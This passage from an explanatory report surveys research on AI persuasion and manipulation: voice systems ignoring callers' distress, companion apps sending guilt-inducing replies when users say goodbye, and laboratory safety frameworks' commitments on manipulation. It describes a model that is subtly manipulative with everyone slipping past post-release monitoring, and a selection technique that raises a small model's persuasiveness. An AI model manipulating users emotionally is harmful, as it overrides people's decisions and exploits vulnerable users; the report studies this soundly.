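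The systems almost always acted on the speaker's words rather than their tone of voice. They ended all 20 calls with the crying caller, approved 19 of the 20 transfers requested in a frightened voice and signed up the sarcastic volunteer every time. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the four systems usually answered correctly. One of Alibaba's systems detected the distress, fear or sarcasm in all 20 recordings that contained it and in none of the matching calm or sincere ones.

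Instructions changed some of this behaviour. When told not to act on the wording alone if the voice suggested distress or coercion, the systems escalated 15 of the 20 transfers requested in a frightened voice, but kept the line open for only one of the 20 crying callers. All the voices were synthetic and each condition had only five runs, so the exact rates may not hold on real calls.

A larger follow-up, *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026), found that systems differ more than this. It tested 28 voice systems on 183 situations, each with fixed wording and at least two versions of the sound. For comparison, Mangla built a simple pipeline that transcribed the call and gave only the words to a language model. A system passed if hearing the call changed its actions more than transcription changed the pipeline's. Of the 23 systems that could take the test, 11 passed.

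Almost all the passes came from situations in which the instructions spelled out what to do about the sound. On emotional calls, the four leading systems clearly beat the words-only pipeline when the rule was stated, but access to the voice gave them no detectable advantage when it wasn't. Mangla made these comparisons after looking at the data, so another team should repeat them. The results do fit the pattern in the bank calls, where one sentence of instruction accounted for most of the difference.

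The evidence on manipulation is mixed. A system that hangs up on a crying caller is not exploiting the caller's distress. But some systems did act on what they heard when given a rule, as in the bank calls, and a seller could easily write such a rule. The seller could not rely on it, since the same kind of instruction barely changed how systems treated the crying caller. The rules in both experiments protected the caller, so neither tested whether the systems would obey a rule to offer a loan when the caller sounds desperate, or whether their training would lead them to refuse.

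### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps show that software can influence people's feelings without emotion recognition. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, examines how such apps reply when a user says goodbye. Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which gives the app a last chance to keep them in the conversation.

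*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Harvard University, 2026) reports in its abstract that an audit of leading apps found manipulative messages in over a third of replies to a farewell. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports six such tactics. In response, users stayed longer and wrote more, in some cases up to 14 times as much after the goodbye as they otherwise would have. Chai and Replika, two of the companies in the study, have millions of active users.

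"Up to 14 times" is the largest increase for the apps, and it starts from a low base, since most people write little after saying goodbye. If they usually send one message, sending 14 might take five minutes. Staying longer also isn't necessarily harmful. But these replies come closer to manipulation than anything in the political experiments, because the user had already decided to leave, and a message that makes them feel guilty pushes them to change that decision without giving them a reason to.

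To do this, the app only has to recognise a farewell, which any chatbot can do from the text. It doesn't need a score for loneliness. The tactic could also appear without anybody planning it, if a developer trains a companion on how long people stay. The Hume Initiative's rule on emotional primacy describes this danger, which arises even in products that emotion-recognition vendors had no part in making.

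These apps are consumer products, so their behaviour is better evidence about commercial incentives than about frontier models as the laboratories release them. A laboratory that sold companionship by the minute would have the same incentives. The EU's ban on manipulative AI might apply, but only if significant harm were likely. Months of lost sleep for a vulnerable teenager might qualify, but one late night probably would not.

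### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

Frontier laboratories publish safety frameworks, in which they name the dangerous abilities they will test for and say what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's original framework included persuasion, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company's recent models had reached the "medium" risk level by early 2025. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three other areas of capability.

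OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new version gives "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most." It explained that the framework covers only severe harms of a defined kind, and that persuasion needs wider solutions, such as labelling the origin of AI-made content. The blogger thezvi quoted this reasoning and rejected it in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

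Outside experts were also divided. One told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation thought OpenAI could reasonably deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service. The researcher added that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than, say, help with making a chemical weapon.

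The experiments described above partly address the point about testing, since researchers have repeatedly measured how far a model moves people's opinions. Deciding what level of persuasion is dangerous is much harder. A model that moves opinions by 10 points in a paid experiment may move them by almost nothing in daily use, so a threshold based on the experiment could be far too strict or, for a companion app, too lax.

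Regulation has since brought the subject back. OpenAI's undated *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets a California law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which supports the AI Act. It lists four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference.

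The commitments on manipulation are less detailed than the others. For cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples of what a model in each tier can do. For manipulation it gives no tiers, calls its approach exploratory, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring is a sensible way to catch an influence campaign, which leaves traces across many accounts, but it would be less useful against a model that is itself slightly manipulative with everybody, because no account would stand out.

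OpenAI's examples of severe harm also fit manipulation badly. They include a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A covert campaign that moved a million voters by 1 percentage point would gain about 10,000 votes, enough to decide a close election, without killing anyone or damaging property. OpenAI's definition of manipulation does cover interference in elections, but without tiers nobody can tell how large an effect a model would need to have before the company held it back.

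Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold for models with powerful manipulative abilities, to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework (2025). It also published manipulation tests with its Gemini 3 Pro model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends those tests to conversations about public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India.

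Those tests measure a model's efficacy (how far it changes what people believe and do) separately from its propensity (how readily it uses manipulative methods). This is useful because a model can be very persuasive and honest, or can try to frighten people and fail. It also addresses a complaint that applies to most of the personality experiments, which measured whether a message worked but not whether it worked by exploiting anyone.

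OpenAI's framework may change again. Constantin reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way after a model came close to a critical threshold for cyber-attacks (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). No new version seems to have appeared by early December, and the stated reason for the rewrite is unrelated to persuasion.

### How far the comparison with the vendors goes

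OpenAI's decision in 2025 resembles what happened at Hume AI, because both companies had written their own rules and could drop or neglect them without asking anybody. But Google DeepMind strengthened its rules five months later, so the vendors' record does not predict what every laboratory will do. The EU code also puts the laboratories under outside pressure that the vendors did not face when they made their promises.

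Laboratories can also enforce their rules more easily. MorphCast's software runs on the customer's device, where the company cannot see how anyone uses it. OpenAI runs its most capable models on its own computers, so it can look for accounts that are conducting an influence campaign, though it may not look hard enough.

Usage policies also matter for emotion recognition, now that general-purpose models can do it. An employer in the EU who plays interview recordings to a chatbot and asks who sounded nervous is probably breaking the AI Act, whatever the laboratory's usage policy allows. In countries with no such law, the policy may be the only restriction, and job candidates cannot enforce it, just as they cannot enforce a vendor's contract.

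A bigger gap is that less capable models can be persuasive too. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, which anyone can download, and used a second model to choose its most persuasive replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger OpenAI model. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks can't restrict someone who does this independently, and a campaign that expected a lab to refuse its business would have good reason to try.

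### A trial with sham emotion scores

None of these experiments varied whether a model could detect people's emotions while it was trying to influence them. The voice studies measured how systems respond to feelings but not whether they can use those feelings to persuade, and the persuasion studies mostly used text. The best way to study the two together would be a randomised trial with sham emotion scores as the control.

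Participants would speak by phone to a voice assistant built on a frontier model. Each would receive a £5 bonus, and the assistant would try to sell them a bad buy, such as £3 insurance against a loss that costs them £1 on average. The model and its instructions would be the same for everyone, and only the information the model received about their voices would differ.

| Group | What the model receives | What the group is for |
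|---|---|---|
| Words only | A transcript of the call | Shows how well the model sells without the voice |
| True scores | The transcript and emotion scores from the participant's own voice | Shows what emotion sensing adds |
| Sham scores | The transcript and emotion scores copied from another participant's call | Shows what any scores add, even irrelevant ones |

The trial needs a sham group because a model told that a person "sounds anxious" may become gentler and sell more, even if the description is of somebody else. The trial would show a benefit from sensing the person's emotions only if the model sold more with true scores than with sham ones. The scores would not have to measure anxiety correctly, because the trial tests only whether they are useful to a seller.

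Sales alone would measure persuasion. To detect manipulation, the researchers would call everyone a week later, explain plainly what the insurance was worth, and offer buyers a refund. They would also check whether the extra sales came mainly from people who had said before the sales call that they felt low. If the model sold more insurance with true emotion scores, the scores would have made it more manipulative if the extra buyers were mostly people who had felt low and wanted a refund, and more persuasive if they were content with their purchase.

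A second set of calls should repeat the trial, changing only the assistant's instructions, from selling to helping people decide. This would show whether a model exploits feelings without being asked, which is the question of propensity that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* raises.

If 30 per cent of the sham group bought the insurance, the trial would need about 1,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 35 per cent, and about 3,800 to detect a rise to 33 per cent. The GPT-4 debates had only 150 for each combination of opponent and information, which is why the correction left their main question open.

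The gain from sensing emotion may well be small. Profiles added little to text conversations, and in El-Tawil and colleagues' tests, the words of a recording were a better guide than its sound to whether the speaker felt good or bad. A stranger on a single call is also easier to resist than a companion that someone has talked to every night for a year. If the phone trial found no effect, the researchers should repeat it over several months inside a companion app, with participants' informed consent, a limit on what they can spend, and a clinician who can stop the trial for anyone who is getting worse.
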